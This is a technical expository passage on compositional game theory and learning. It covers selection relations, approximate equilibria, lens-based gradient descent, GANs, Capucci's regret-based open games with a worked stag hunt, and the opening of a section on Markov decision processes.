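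They build the whole arena first and assign the preferences last, because preferences do not compose the way arenas do. The Nash product of two selection relations differs from a joint preference over both choices, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. A similar problem arises when the players can choose between several games, because the games don't determine which player chooses. In one of their examples, the choice is made by majority vote, with a default game if there is no majority.

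### Agents that try to predict

The outcomes in R need not be numbers. If R is the same set as X, the continuation k returns an element of X, and an agent can aim to make its choice equal the outcome. A choice x is acceptable for k under the fixed-point relation when x = k(x). Bolt, Hedges and Winschel describe an agent with this rule as trying to predict a future value.

Their coordination game has two such agents, each trying to predict the other's choice, and its equilibria are the pairs (x, x). It is isomorphic to an ordinary coordination game with numerical payoffs, such as two people trying to meet in New York. They also mention a voting contest with three "Keynesian" agents, who want to vote with the majority. Suppose the options are A and B. If the other two voters both choose A, the majority is A whatever the third does, so only a vote for A is a fixed point. If the others split,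 the third vote decides the majority, so either vote is a fixed point. The equilibria are therefore AAA and BBB.

If a correct prediction has payoff 1 and a wrong one has payoff 0, argmax agrees with the fixed-point rule exactly when a correct prediction exists. Suppose instead that the agent predicts heads or tails and the outcome is always the opposite. The fixed-point rule accepts neither prediction, whereas argmax accepts both, since both have payoff 0. Over a finite set of choices, argmax always accepts something, so it can't represent an aim that might be impossible to achieve.

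The fixed-point agent also nearly supplies the missing counterpart to the counit, a component that would turn feedback into a value a player could observe. It has the right boundary, and in equilibrium it emits the same value that it later receives as feedback, but out of equilibrium the two values differ.

Bolt, Hedges and Winschel tried to ignore this difference by treating two games as equivalent if they behave alike in every equilibrium. But replacing the parts of a game with equivalent parts can produce a game that is not equivalent to the original. They infer that a compositional comparison has to cover all contexts.

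### Agents that accept near misses

Exact optimisation may be impractical, or impossible when the payoffs are uncertain. The usual relaxation allows a tolerance t and accepts x when k(x) ≥ k(x') − t for every alternative x'. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, defines a relaxation for any selection relation, including those that don't maximise anything. The relaxed relation accepts x for k if the original accepts x for some function k' that differs from k by at most t at every choice. Both definitions measure closeness in payoffs, so an accepted choice may be far from the optimal one. Ghani first tried to measure closeness between choices, but found that the mathematics worked less well.

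For argmax, Ghani shows that his relaxation with tolerance t accepts only choices whose payoffs are within 2t of the best. If payoffs are real-valued and the set of choices is finite, it accepts every such choice, because raising that choice's payoff by t and lowering every other payoff by t makes it optimal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gains exactly 1 by defecting instead of cooperating. With any tolerance below 1/2, in Ghani's sense, two separate agents still accept only DD. At 1/2, each accepts both moves whatever the other does, so all four profiles become solutions. A small increase in tolerance can therefore remove all of the game's predictive content.

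Ghani mainly asks whether approximation respects composition. It does for the Nash product when the agents choose from finite sets. Relaxing the combined game then gives the same solutions as relaxing each agent separately, which Ghani calls surprising. The proof works because each agent's test depends only on that agent's own payoffs with the other's choice fixed, so two separate adjustments to the payoffs can always be combined into one adjusted payoff function.

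For games played in sequence, he proves only that every solution of the relaxed whole is a solution of the relaxed parts, and he thinks the converse is unlikely. A small example shows that the converse can fail. An agent chooses L or R, and a later stage ignores the choice except to deduct 1 from the payoff for L. If we relax the agent by 1/2, she accepts L, even though it is 1 worse than R. If we instead adjust the final payoff by up to 1/2, she still rejects L, because the adjustment affects L and R equally and L remains 1 worse. So a tolerant agent is not equivalent to an inaccurate payoff function when another stage lies between them.

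Ghani's result for games played in sequence requires that the later stage's backward map not magnify differences in feedback. The machine satisfies this condition because subtracting running costs leaves differences between awards unchanged. A stage that tripled the feedback would violate it and could turn small errors into large ones. Ghani also uses the relaxation to define the distance between two selection relations as the smallest tolerance at which each accepts everything the other does. For finite sets of choices, replacing each agent in a Nash product with one at distance at most t from it changes the combined relation by at most t.

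### Drawn as states

Capucci and colleagues draw the two argmax agents as boxes plugged into the arena's parameter ports, with a gap between the boxes to show that the agents do not communicate. A box with nothing before it normally denotes a state. But a state at these ports would pick one pair of moves and discard the feedback, whereas a selection relation has to take the payoff function into account. In a footnote, they concede that this part of the drawing is informal and suggest that selection relations might become states in some larger category, or might simply be decorations on the boundary.

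Later work from the CyberCat Institute makes the first suggestion more concrete. *Iteration optics* (2024) conjectures a general way to add new states to a category, given a set of states for each boundary and a rule for combining them side by side. *Dependent optics II* (2025) presents a theorem by Hermida and Tennent that constructs the smallest suitable category containing the additions. The post uses a version that adds costates, and notes that the original adds states. It applies the theorem to rebuild optics from simpler parts, and does not discuss selection relations. But selection relations have the required form, with the Nash product as the combining rule, so the theorem should apply to them too.

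This solution would discard information about a game's outcome. In the enlarged category, a selection relation followed by a lens equals the pushforward of that relation along the lens. A closed Prisoner's Dilemma is a selection relation followed by a payoff costate, so it equals a pushforward to the trivial boundary. Only two selection relations exist there, because there is only one context to accept or reject. The result records whether the game has a solution but not which one, so the version that gives DD equals the version that gives CC. The 2021 construction avoids this by keeping the set of strategy profiles as part of the game.

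### Rewiring and branching

Capucci, Ghani and colleagues also leave open how selection functions interact with reparametrisation. Argmax makes sense for any set of choices with real payoffs, but pushing it along a lens need not give argmax at the other end, as the example of the operator's 5 litres shows. They would like to know what kind of mathematical object a uniform recipe like argmax is, because an answer could let modellers extend operations on arenas automatically to games. For now, a modeller who rewires the ports has to specify the preferences again.

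A related restriction is that the 2021 operators for choosing between games require the utilities at the output end to have the same type in every branch. The CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) makes progress on this by allowing the type of outcome to depend on the choice. For instance, deciding to play chess could lead to a win, a draw or a loss, and deciding to stay at home could lead to a refund. The resulting category of selection relations has all colimits, which are general constructions for gluing objects together. The author admits having no serious examples of the new relations, but expects them to arise from gluing ordinary ones. Argmax still uses a fixed set of outcomes, the real numbers.

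The post's proof method does not carry over to limits, the dual constructions, because pushforward preserves unions of selection relations but not always intersections. Suppose a lens merges two choices, a and b, into one. If one relation accepts only a and another accepts only b, their intersection accepts nothing. After the merger, both relations accept the merged choice, so their intersection does too.

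Outcomes that depend on the choice require dependent lenses, and games with chance require optics. According to the CyberCat Institute's 2025 post, a team of five spent two years unifying them and found a construction, but had not yet written the paper.

### A learner's resting points

A selection relation can also describe a learner, a system that repeatedly adjusts its parameter. In his talk, Capucci says that a learner produces its own selection function, which accepts a parameter when gradient descent returns it unchanged. If the filter's controller adds the slope 1 − p/2 to the setting after each round, the accepted setting is p = 2, as it was for argmax. Subtracting the slope instead also leaves p = 2 unchanged, because the slope there is zero. The two learners therefore have the same selection relation, although one adjusts the setting to raise the score and the other to lower it.

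## Losses in gradient-based learning

A selection relation cannot distinguish a learner that raises a score from one that lowers it if both stop at the same setting, but a model that includes their individual updates can. In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) build such a model for supervised learning, assembling the whole learner from lenses. Supervised learning adjusts a function's parameter until its outputs match given answers, called targets.

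### The four parts of a learner

The model is a function that takes a parameter p and an input x and returns a prediction. In a neural network, p is the list of weights. The model's backward map is its reverse derivative, which takes a change v at the output and returns the corresponding changes at the parameter and the input. For the model p·x, these changes are x·v and p·v. By the chain rule, the lens of a composite function is the composite of its parts' lenses, so backpropagation through a deep network is lens composition.

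The second part is the loss map, which scores a prediction y against a target t. Machine learning usually treats it as a function of two inputs. Cruttwell and colleagues treat it as a process with a parameter port, like the model, and the target enters through that port. For half the squared error, ½(y − t)², the backward map takes a number u and returns u(y − t) to the prediction and u(t − y) to the target. (Their example prints these two in the opposite order, but their later update formula has the right sign.)

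The loss map outputs a loss and receives a number u in return. The third part, a costate, supplies u. Cruttwell and colleagues call the costate the learning rate and usually give it the constant value −ε, for a small positive ε. Capucci and colleagues use the constant 1, which they identify with the usually invisible initial factor of 1 in backpropagation.

The fourth part is the update rule, a lens on the parameter port. Its forward map passes the current parameter to the model, and its backward map combines that parameter with the change the model returns. Cruttwell and colleagues add the change, while Capucci and colleagues subtract a multiple of it, where the multiple is the learning rate.

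Some update rules also store earlier changes. In Nesterov momentum, the forward map shifts the parameter by a multiple of the stored change before the model uses it. In simpler rules, the forward map passes the parameter on unchanged, so Cruttwell and colleagues cite Nesterov momentum as evidence that an update rule really is a lens.

### One step of training

Let the model be p·x, with p = 2, x = 3 and target 5, and let the loss be half the squared error. With the costate at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 in the update, one step runs as follows:

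1. The model predicts 6, and the loss map returns 0.5.
2. The costate sends back 1.
3. The loss map multiplies this by the error, 6 − 5, and sends 1 to the prediction.
4. The model sends 3 to the parameter port and 2 to the input.
5. The update replaces 2 with 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

The new prediction is 5.1 and the loss falls to 0.005. In the other convention, the costate sends back −0.1, the parameter port receives −0.3, and the update adds this to the parameter, again giving 1.7. The reverse derivative is linear in the change it carries, so a constant factor can move from the costate to the update without affecting the result. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, puts the same factor on the loss.

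The value of the loss, 0.5, doesn't affect the step, because the costate is constant and only the slope of the loss is passed backwards. If we fix the target and compose the loss map with the costate 1, we get a costate on predictions, y ↦ y − 5. This costate assigns each prediction the slope of a score, whereas a payoff function would assign the score itself. The difference matters in the next section, which compares these slopes with regret.

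Carrying y ↦ y − 5 back through the model gives 9p − 15 at the parameter port. The update therefore sends p to 0.1p + 1.5, so p goes from 2 to 1.7, 1.67, 1.667 and so on towards 5/3, where the prediction is exactly 5. Above a learning rate of 2/9, each step overshoots by more than the last. At 0.3, the first two steps raise the loss from 0.5 to about 1.4 and then 4.2. The loss map and target are unchanged, so the loss is still lowest at 5/3, but the learner moves away from it.

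Cruttwell and colleagues also implemented their construction as a Python library. A model built with it classified handwritten digits with accuracy comparable to the same model in Keras, a deep learning framework.

### Where the objective sits

Changing any one of several components changes what the learner moves towards. The table starts from the step above, where the costate is 1 and the update subtracts.

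| Change | Feedback to parameter | New parameter | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Target 7 instead of 5 | −3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Loss t·y instead of half the squared error | 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Costate −1 instead of 1 | −3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Update adds instead of subtracting | 3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The target alone doesn't determine an objective. Under the loss t·y, the number 5 is no longer a value to match, and further steps push the prediction below zero without limit. The second, fourth and fifth rows have the same new parameter, but only the learner with target 7 is approaching a target. The other two are moving away from 5, and their loss has risen from 0.5 to 1.805. (Making both sign changes at once restores 1.7.)

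The costate can change which objective the learner descends, as well as the sign and speed of its steps. Cruttwell and colleagues mention the costate −εl, where l is the loss, as a way to take larger steps when the prediction is further off. Since l times the slope of l is the slope of ½l², a learner with this costate descends ½l² instead of l. Suppose the input is always 1, so that the model outputs p, and the targets are 0, 0 and 3 in rotation. With a constant costate and small steps, p settles near the mean, 1. With −εl it settles near 1.33, because squaring the loss gives more weight to the distant target.

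In Boolean circuits, another of their examples, the costate is essential. Values are 0 or 1, and addition is exclusive-or, so 1 + 1 = 0. The loss t + y is 1 exactly when the prediction is wrong. Its backward map returns whatever the costate supplies, without comparing y with t, so a constant costate of 1 could flip a parameter even after a correct prediction. Cruttwell and colleagues therefore use the costate that returns the loss itself. If the model multiplies p by x, with p = 0, x = 1 and target 1, the loss is 1 and p receives an update of 1, which flips it to 1. The loss is then 0, so p stays at 1. The sign of the update has no effect because adding and subtracting are the same operation.

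### Changing the input instead

The backward pass also sends feedback to the input and the target, and ordinary training discards this feedback. Deep dreaming uses the feedback to the input by fixing the parameter and attaching the update rule to the input port. In the worked step, the input receives feedback of 2, so it moves from 3 to 2.8, and the prediction falls to 5.6.

If a trained image classifier is given a landscape as input and "cat" as the target, repeated updates to the input make the landscape look more like whatever the network classifies as a cat. Practitioners usually maximise one output of the network instead of matching a target. Cruttwell and colleagues obtain this version by using the loss t·y, extended to several outputs as a dot product, with a positive learning rate. The vector t then selects which output to raise, and the update doesn't depend on the current prediction.

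An update rule on the target port would also reduce the loss. In the worked step, the target receives −1, so subtracting a tenth of it moves the target from 5 to 5.1, and the loss falls to 0.405. The loss map is symmetric in the prediction and target. The target is the standard for the prediction because the modeller holds it fixed and updates the parameter.

### Two networks with opposite updates

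A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together. A generator turns random inputs into samples, such as images, and a discriminator gives each sample a score, which is low for samples that look like real data. Capucci and colleagues attach gradient descent to the generator's parameter port and gradient ascent to the discriminator's. Both updates use the same training signal, but the generator's lowers the scores of generated samples while the discriminator's raises them.

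To see how the signs work, suppose the generator outputs its own parameter, p = 2, and the discriminator assigns each sample a cost of q times its value, with q = −1. The generated sample costs −2 and a real sample of 3 costs −3, so the discriminator correctly gives the real one a lower cost. A costate of 1 on the generated sample's cost sends −1 to the generator's port and 2 to the discriminator's. At a learning rate of 0.1, descent moves p to 2.1, closer to the real sample. Ascent moves q to −0.8, which raises the cost of the original generated sample to −1.6. If the discriminator descended too, q would move to −1.2 and both networks would lower the same cost.

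The discriminator must also learn from real samples. Capucci and colleagues run a second copy of it on real data, with the same weights, and add the two gradients. Their footnote sets the costates to 1. Taken literally, this would raise the cost of real samples as well. In the example, the discriminator's port would receive 2 + 3 = 5, q would move to −0.5, and the gap between the two costs would shrink from 1 to 0.5. With a costate of −1 on the real sample, the port receives 2 − 3 = −1, q moves to −1.1, and the gap grows to 1.1. The discriminator's objective therefore depends on the sign of the costate at each output as well as on the sign of its update.

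*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2021 paper, derives a standard kind of GAN from the dot-product loss. It replaces the target with the fixed vector (1, −1), whose dot product with the two costs is their difference.

They also point out that the discriminator is effectively the generator's loss function. The parameters of this loss are weights with their own update rule. In the example, the feedback to the generator changes from −1 to −1.1 after one corrected discriminator step, so the generator's objective shifts during training. The generator is also a changing source of training data for the discriminator. Each network is part of the other's environment, like the players in an open game.

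The 2024 paper defines ascent and descent as separate lenses and runs them in parallel, so that p becomes p − p' while q becomes q + q'. Some update rules for two parameters, such as competitive gradient descent, don't split into separate parts like this. In Boolean circuits, ascent and descent coincide, so the two networks could not have opposite updates, and the paper concludes that GANs can't be modelled there.

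### An error function fixed in advance

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, put the loss elsewhere. Their learner, which later work calls an open learner, has a parameter set and three functions. The first computes the prediction. The second, the update, takes the parameter, an input and a target and returns a new parameter. The third, the request, takes the same data and returns a corrected input, which becomes the target for the learner upstream.

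Without requests, learners would not compose. If one learner feeds another, the training data include the first input and the final output but not what should pass between them. The second learner's request supplies this intermediate value.

Fong and colleagues fix an error function e and a step size at the start. Their main theorem is that gradient descent with these choices is a functor from parametrised functions to learners. Training a whole network therefore gives the same result as training each part on the requests it receives. The loss is part of the rule that turns every function into a learner and is not represented by any component of the network, so changing it changes every learner at once.

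For the worked step with squared error, the update again gives 1.7, and the request is x − p(px − t) = 3 − 2 = 1. Using the request as the input doesn't always reduce the error, although Fong and colleagues interpret it that way. Here, an input of 1 gives a prediction of 2, which is further from the target of 5 than the original prediction of 6, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The request still passes the same feedback upstream as the lens version did, because a learner that produced 3 and receives 1 as its target has an error of 2.

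A slope can be encoded as a target in this way only if, for each prediction, every possible slope of the error function corresponds to exactly one target. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error doesn't, because its slope is only ever 1 or −1. Cruttwell and colleagues object that machine learning practice has no such constraint. Their version avoids the constraint by sending slopes backwards directly and attaching the loss map once, at the end.

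They also correct a flaw in the theorem. Fong and colleagues treat two parametrised functions as the same if they differ only in how they label the parameter, but relabelling can change the gradient descent step. Suppose we use r = 2p as the parameter and write the model as rx/2. The starting value is r = 4, the feedback is 1.5, and the new value is 3.85, which corresponds to p = 1.925 instead of 1.7. The step is different even though the functions, data, loss and resting point are the same.

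*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) reuses the 2017 functor, including its condition on the error function. It allows the error to be the temporal-difference error of Q-learning, which learns the value of actions from the gap between successive estimates.

### Learners as open games

*From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) translates these learners into open games. Parameters become strategies, predictions become moves, and requests become coplay. The continuation k assigns a target to each prediction, and the best response to a parameter is the parameter that the update returns.

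In the worked example, with k always returning 5, the best response to 2 is 1.7. The term "best response" is misleading here, because 5/3 would do better. A player using argmax would choose 5/3 immediately, whereas the learner takes one gradient step towards it. The equilibria are the parameters that the update leaves unchanged, so 5/3 is still the only equilibrium.

Hedges notes that k specifies more than a single target, because it also gives what the target would have been after other predictions. If k returns one more than the learner's prediction, the parameter in the example rises by 0.3 every round and the game has no equilibrium. A single training pair can't express such a context. Hedges suggests that these counterfactual targets are the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory.

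The translation also leaves the objective hidden, because the values that return to the learner are targets rather than payoffs and the error function remains inside the update. Even when k varies, the learner uses only its value at the current prediction, while argmax compares its values across all moves. Hedges identifies argmax as the point where optimisation of real numbers enters compositional game theory, and asks whether a suitably connected learner could replace it.

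He had informally tried something similar in a program for a market with two competing firms, replacing each firm's exact best response with one step of gradient descent. Repeating the steps led quickly to the market equilibrium. He says this was not formally an instance of his translation, and that iterated best responses in games do not typically converge. He also left open how to express a GAN as a game between its two networks, a question Capucci and colleagues took up two years later with their opposing updates.

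### Other representations of loss

*DiagrammaticLearning* (2025) replaces the single loss map at the end of a network with a loss derived from a diagram. The modeller draws a graph of models and data and assigns each node a way of measuring discrepancy. The method finds parallel paths, which are different routes between the same two nodes, and combines their disagreements into one loss. For example, one path might double a number and then multiply it by 0.4, while the other leaves it unchanged. Starting from 5, the paths give 4 and 5, and training would penalise the difference. The objective is therefore a set of equations that the models should approximately satisfy.

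*Learning Is a Kan Extension* (2025) presents error minimisation as a Kan extension, a standard construction for extending one functor along another. It represents error as a generalised functor that assigns a form of information loss to transformations between datasets. One of its theorems is that left adjoints, category theory's best approximations to an inverse, produce a global error minimiser for any input dataset. Like argmax, this account specifies a solution but gives no update rule by which a learner would reach it.

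*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) makes the loss function part of each object in a category, along with a parameter and a data distribution. An arrow is a training trajectory that descends the gradient of the loss, with some noise, and it joins two objects with the same data and loss. A single arrow therefore can't represent the training of a GAN's generator, because the generator's loss changes whenever the discriminator updates.

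## Regret: putting players' deliberation inside the system

Gradient descent relies on feedback about changes the learner has not yet made. Players in a game also need to know about moves they did not make, since a move is a best response only if no alternative is better. But in open games with agency, the backward pass gives each player only the payoff for the move they played. The comparison with other moves happens outside the arena, when the modeller applies the selection relation.

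In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) rebuilds open games so that this comparison happens within the model. The word "diegetic" comes from the study of narrative. Dialogue is diegetic because it occurs in the world of the story, whereas a soundtrack is extra-diegetic. The equilibrium test in earlier open games is extra-diegetic in this sense.

He considers this a serious flaw in a framework he helped write. Capucci and colleagues had described agents as processes plugged into an arena's parameter ports. Unlike gradient descent, a selection relation is not such a process, so by their own definition open games with agency contain no agents. He also complains that in most games coplay either passes feedback on unchanged or discards it, which makes it hard to see why the model has a backward pass at all.

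### Sending whole payoff functions backwards

The first change is that the feedback on the backward wire at a boundary with outputs Y is now a function Y → R, which gives a payoff for every possible output, instead of a single payoff in R.

Coplay then follows from play. If f : X → Y is a play function and u : Y → R arrives from the right, the function to send left is x ↦ u(f(x)). When the play function also takes a strategy, the current strategy ω̄ and the current input x̄ produce the output, and the backward pass returns two functions:

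- to the parameter port, ω ↦ u(play(ω, x̄));
- to whatever lies upstream, x ↦ u(play(ω̄, x)).

Each function varies one argument and holds the other at its current value. For example, the filtered machine from the first section, without its running costs or the penalty for stronger filtering, turns x hours and a filter setting p into 2x − p litres. The inspector awards 10 − y points for y litres. At x̄ = 3 and p̄ = 2, the controller receives the function p ↦ 4 + p and the upstream end receives x ↦ 12 − 2x. Previously, both would have received the number 6.

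The far end needs a new kind of costate, since it must now answer each outcome with a whole function. One option is to return the payoff function u whatever the outcome. The other is the regret function

Δu(ȳ)(y) = u(y) − u(ȳ),

which gives, for the outcome ȳ that occurred, the change in payoff that each alternative y would have brought. It is positive where the alternative is better and zero at ȳ itself. (Textbooks often reserve the word "regret" for the largest of these changes.)

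For a player who maximises, the two costates lead to the same choice, because subtracting a constant from a function doesn't move its peak. Other players may need one and not the other. For example, a player who would settle for any payoff of at least 2 needs the payoffs themselves, because regrets are only differences between payoffs. Regret also requires payoffs that we can subtract, which rules out a bare list such as win, draw and loss. Capucci nevertheless finds regret more convincing conceptually, because it resembles a derivative.

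The learner from the previous section, which predicted 6 when the target was 5, shows how close the resemblance is. Its loss was 0.5 and the slope there was 1. For a move to 5.9, the slope predicts a change in loss of −0.1, and the regret function gives the true change, −0.095. For a move to 5, the slope predicts −1, but the true change is −0.5. For a move to 4, the slope predicts −2, but the loss would not change. The slope approximates the regret function well only for small moves, and a game with two moves has no small ones, so its players need the whole function.

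### Splitting the feedback among players

Suppose two players choose x̄ and ȳ, and a joint payoff function u comes back, with a value for every pair of choices. Capucci divides it with a map he calls the Nashator:

(x̄, ȳ, u) ↦ (u(−, ȳ), u(x̄, −)).

The dash marks the argument that remains free. Each player receives a function of their own choice, with the other player's choice held fixed. Each payoff is usually a list with one number per player, and each player looks at their own entry.

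The Nashator loses information because neither function covers the case in which both players switch. The modeller can therefore build a two-stage game in two ways. If they lift the whole play function at once, a single port receives the joint payoff function, so the two players form a coalition and can consider switching together. If they lift the stages one at a time and then compose them, this applies the Nashator, so each player can consider only their own deviations. No standard map turns these competitors back into a coalition, since its members would have to agree on how to share their payoffs.

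If a player moves in both the first and third stages, lifting each stage separately would split her into two players. Capucci therefore lifts the whole game first, copies her strategy to both of her stages, and only then uses the Nashator to separate her from her opponent.

### Players as update rules

The construction adds players last, as lenses on the parameter port. The forward map of a player's lens passes the current strategy to the arena. The backward map takes that strategy and the payoff function that comes back from the arena, and returns the set of strategies the player would now accept, which for a maximising player is the argmax of the payoff function.

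The modeller puts the players side by side, places the Nashator between them and the arena, and closes the arena with a starting state and a payoff costate. This gives a function G that takes a strategy profile and returns the set of all combinations of the players' best responses to it. In open games with agency, the Nash product combined the players' responses. Capucci notes in a 2022 conference submission, an earlier version of the paper, that the new construction reproduces the Nash product for players whose rule ignores their current strategy.

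Capucci proves that a profile ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when ω̄ belongs to G(ω̄). He states the theorem for the constant costate, but it also holds for regret because both have the same argmax.

A profile ω̄ that belongs to G(ω̄) is a fixed point only in a weak sense, because the system need not stay there. In one profile of the two-stage game from the section on contexts, player 1 picks R and player 2 always answers r. Player 1's regret function gives −1 for L and 0 for R, so she keeps R. Player 2's gives 0 for both "always r" and "match", because both plans answer R with r. The profile is therefore a fixed point, but the system may move to R with "match", and from there player 1 would gain 2 by switching to L. The equilibria at L are more stable, because L remains player 1's only best response even if player 2 switches between "match" and "always l".

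### The correspondence with learners

In the slides for his talk *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (2022), Capucci organises the comparison around states, changes, values and valuations. The last two rows below come from the published paper.

| | Gradient-based learner | Game |
|---|---|---|
| States | points, such as predictions or parameters | moves or strategies |
| Changes | tangent vectors, which are directions of small movement | deviations to any alternative |
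| Values | losses | payoffs |
| Valuations | covectors, which give each direction a rate of change | functions that give each alternative a payoff |
| Start of the backward pass | derivative of the loss | regret function, or the payoff function itself |
| Rule for carrying valuations back | reverse derivative | composition with play |
| Rule for turning a valuation into a change | gradient | selection function |

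The last row shows that a learner also makes a selection. A covector gives only the rate of change in each direction, so the learner needs a way to measure the length of a change before it can choose a direction. The gradient points in the direction of greatest increase per unit of length, which is also an argmax. Different measures of length give different steps, which is why relabelling the weight in the previous section changed the result of gradient descent. To lower its loss, a learner steps in the opposite direction.

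The analogy fails when feedback reaches two controllers. If changing one weight raises the loss at rate a and changing another raises it at rate b, changing both raises it at rate a + b. Splitting a covector between two learners therefore loses no information, whereas the Nashator discards information about what would happen if both players changed strategy at once. Capucci traces much of the distinctive behaviour of non-cooperative games to this difference. He adds that competitive gradient descent, a method for training two networks, combines covectors in a different way that does lose information, and that the resulting learners behave as if they were competing.

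### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose stag (S) or hare (H). Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (4, 4) for SS, (0, 3) for SH, (3, 0) for HS and (3, 3) for HH.

Suppose that both players currently hunt hare. Subtracting (3, 3) from every payoff gives the joint regret function, which is (1, 1) at SS, (−3, 0) at SH, (0, −3) at HS and (0, 0) at HH. The Nashator gives player 1 the first entries at SH and HH, so her regret function is −3 for stag and 0 for hare. Player 2's is the same. Neither would switch, so HH is a fixed point. The Nashator gives neither player the entry (1, 1) at SS, which shows that both would gain by switching together. A coalition that received the joint function and maximised the sum of its entries would move to SS.

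The same calculation at each profile gives the following changes.

| Current profile | Player 1's change from switching | Player 2's change from switching | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | −1 | −1 | SS |
| HH | −3 | −3 | HH |
| SH | 3 | 1 | HS |
| HS | 1 | 3 | SH |

The fixed points, SS and HH, are the game's Nash equilibria in pure strategies. To turn G into a process that runs over time, we need a rule for picking one profile from each set. Here every set contains only one profile, so we can use that profile as the next round's strategies.

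From SH, player 1 switches to hare to gain 3 and player 2 switches to stag to gain 1, which takes them to HS. Player 1 gains the 3 points, but player 2 now hunts stag alone, so his payoff falls from 3 to 0. In the next round they both switch back, and the system alternates between SH and HS forever. Each player averages 1.5 points a round, half of what hunting hare would guarantee. Each player's regret is correct if the other player doesn't switch, but in every round both do.

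If only one player updates at a time, the cycle disappears. From SH, the hunters reach HH if player 1 goes first and SS if player 2 does. Such updates must stop eventually because the stag hunt is a potential game, meaning that a single function tracks what each player gains by switching alone. One function that does this is 0 at SS, −1 at SH and HS, and 2 at HH. Each profitable switch by one player raises it, but the simultaneous move from SH to HS leaves it at −1. The function describes both hunters' incentives, but neither hunter has it as an objective. It is highest at HH, even though both hunters would earn more at SS.

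Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that such cycles are typical of large two-player potential games with randomly drawn payoffs. If each player has enough moves, simultaneous best responses fall into a cycle of two profiles within about 16 rounds, with probability at least 99%. Combining one player's move from the first profile with the other player's move from the second gives an equilibrium, just as SH and HS recombine into SS and HH. In their simulations with three or more players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium instead rose towards one as the number of moves grew.

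Taking turns doesn't always help outside potential games. *Best response dynamics playing sequences and convergence to equilibrium in random games* reports that when players update in a fixed cyclic order, they reach a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. They reach one far more often when the order is random.

Another remedy is to soften argmax. Under the softmax rule, a player chooses each move with a probability that rises with its payoff, and a temperature parameter controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, simultaneous updates in the stag hunt no longer cycle from SH but settle where each hunter chooses stag about 6% of the time. This is only near an equilibrium, since either hunter could gain about 0.16 by always choosing hare. At temperature 0.1, the hunters again alternate almost exactly between SH and HS. The CyberCat Institute's *Exploring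 best response dynamics* (2024) reports a similar threshold in random games with eight players and eight moves. Play settled within a few rounds at a temperature of 0.01 but failed to settle at 0.001.

### What moved inside, and what did not

A component of the model now compares the alternatives, but the payoff function still comes from the context. If a shared stag were worth 2 to each hunter instead of 4, hare would always be the best response, HH would be the only fixed point, and play from SH would reach it in one round. The arena and the players would be unchanged. Capucci considers the objection that the payoff function belongs in the arena and replies that closing an arena too early makes it harder to compose with other games.

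The modeller still chooses the players' preference. If we replace argmax with argmin and leave the payoffs, the arena and the Nashator alone, the hunters' fixed points and cycle trade places. SH and HS become fixed points, because each player already has the lowest payoff available against the other's move, and SS and HH now lead to each other. The regret functions are the same in both versions, and only the players' lenses determine whether a positive regret is a reason to move. The backward map receives the current strategy as well as the payoff function, so Capucci suggests that a strategy could itself encode a player's preferences, such as risk aversion, though a modeller would still have to specify how.

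His claim to have got rid of equilibrium predicates also needs qualifying. G contains no test for equilibrium, but finding the equilibria still requires a search for profiles that belong to their own best-response sets, and that search is not part of the game's dynamics. He complained that, with the older games, nobody could tell which equilibria they would converge to without packing up the arena. The theorem identifies the possible resting points but does not cover convergence. He leaves to future work the study of trajectories away from equilibrium and a general method for extracting equilibria and for deriving those of a composite game from those of its parts.

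Capucci describes the paper's ideas as "not fully formed yet", and one gap directly affects composition. The published construction fixes a single set of payoffs for all games, although games with different numbers of players need different sets. It also lets every player see everyone else's payoffs. Capucci says a better version would attach payoffs to each boundary separately. The slides already do this, and they also allow an arbitrary coplay function, using the same formula that carried the inspector's rule back through the machine in the first section.

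Regret is less safe in that more general setting. Suppose the machine's backward map multiplies the inspector's points by the hours worked. With the constant costate, the operator maximises x(10 − 2x), which peaks at 2.5 hours. If the inspector sends back regrets instead, an operator starting at 2.5 hours maximises x(5 − 2x), which peaks at 1.25, so the optimum is no longer a fixed point. The published theorem avoids this because its backward pass only composes functions, without rescaling them.

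Software for open games has since taken a different approach. The Open Game Engine, a program for building games and checking their equilibria, originally reported whether each player's strategy was optimal and what the best alternative would have been. The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes a version adapted for learning, which sends a payoff out through the parameter port to an optimiser that adjusts the strategy to raise the payoff. The developers keep the optimiser outside the open games framework because it runs faster there. They have used this version in a pilot project on ticket pricing with a major airline. They have strong guarantees of convergence when one competitor's pricing policy is fixed and the other learns a response, but few when both learn at once, although they report that the method usually works well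 in practice.

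## Rewards and values in repeated interaction

An airline that learns a pricing policy sets prices again and again, and today's price can affect what it is able to sell tomorrow. The immediate payoff for a move is then not enough to rank the move. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set S of situations that the system can be in;
- a set A of actions;
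- a transition function f, which gives the next situation for each situation and action;
- a reward function U, which gives a number for each situation and action.

Textbooks call the situations "states", but they are not the states of lens theory. "Markov" means that the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action.

A policy π picks an action for each situation. To compare policies, we need to turn a stream of rewards into one number. The standard way is to choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ for every step of delay. The value function V of a policy gives the resulting total for each starting situation:

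V(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With one situation, one action, a reward of 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

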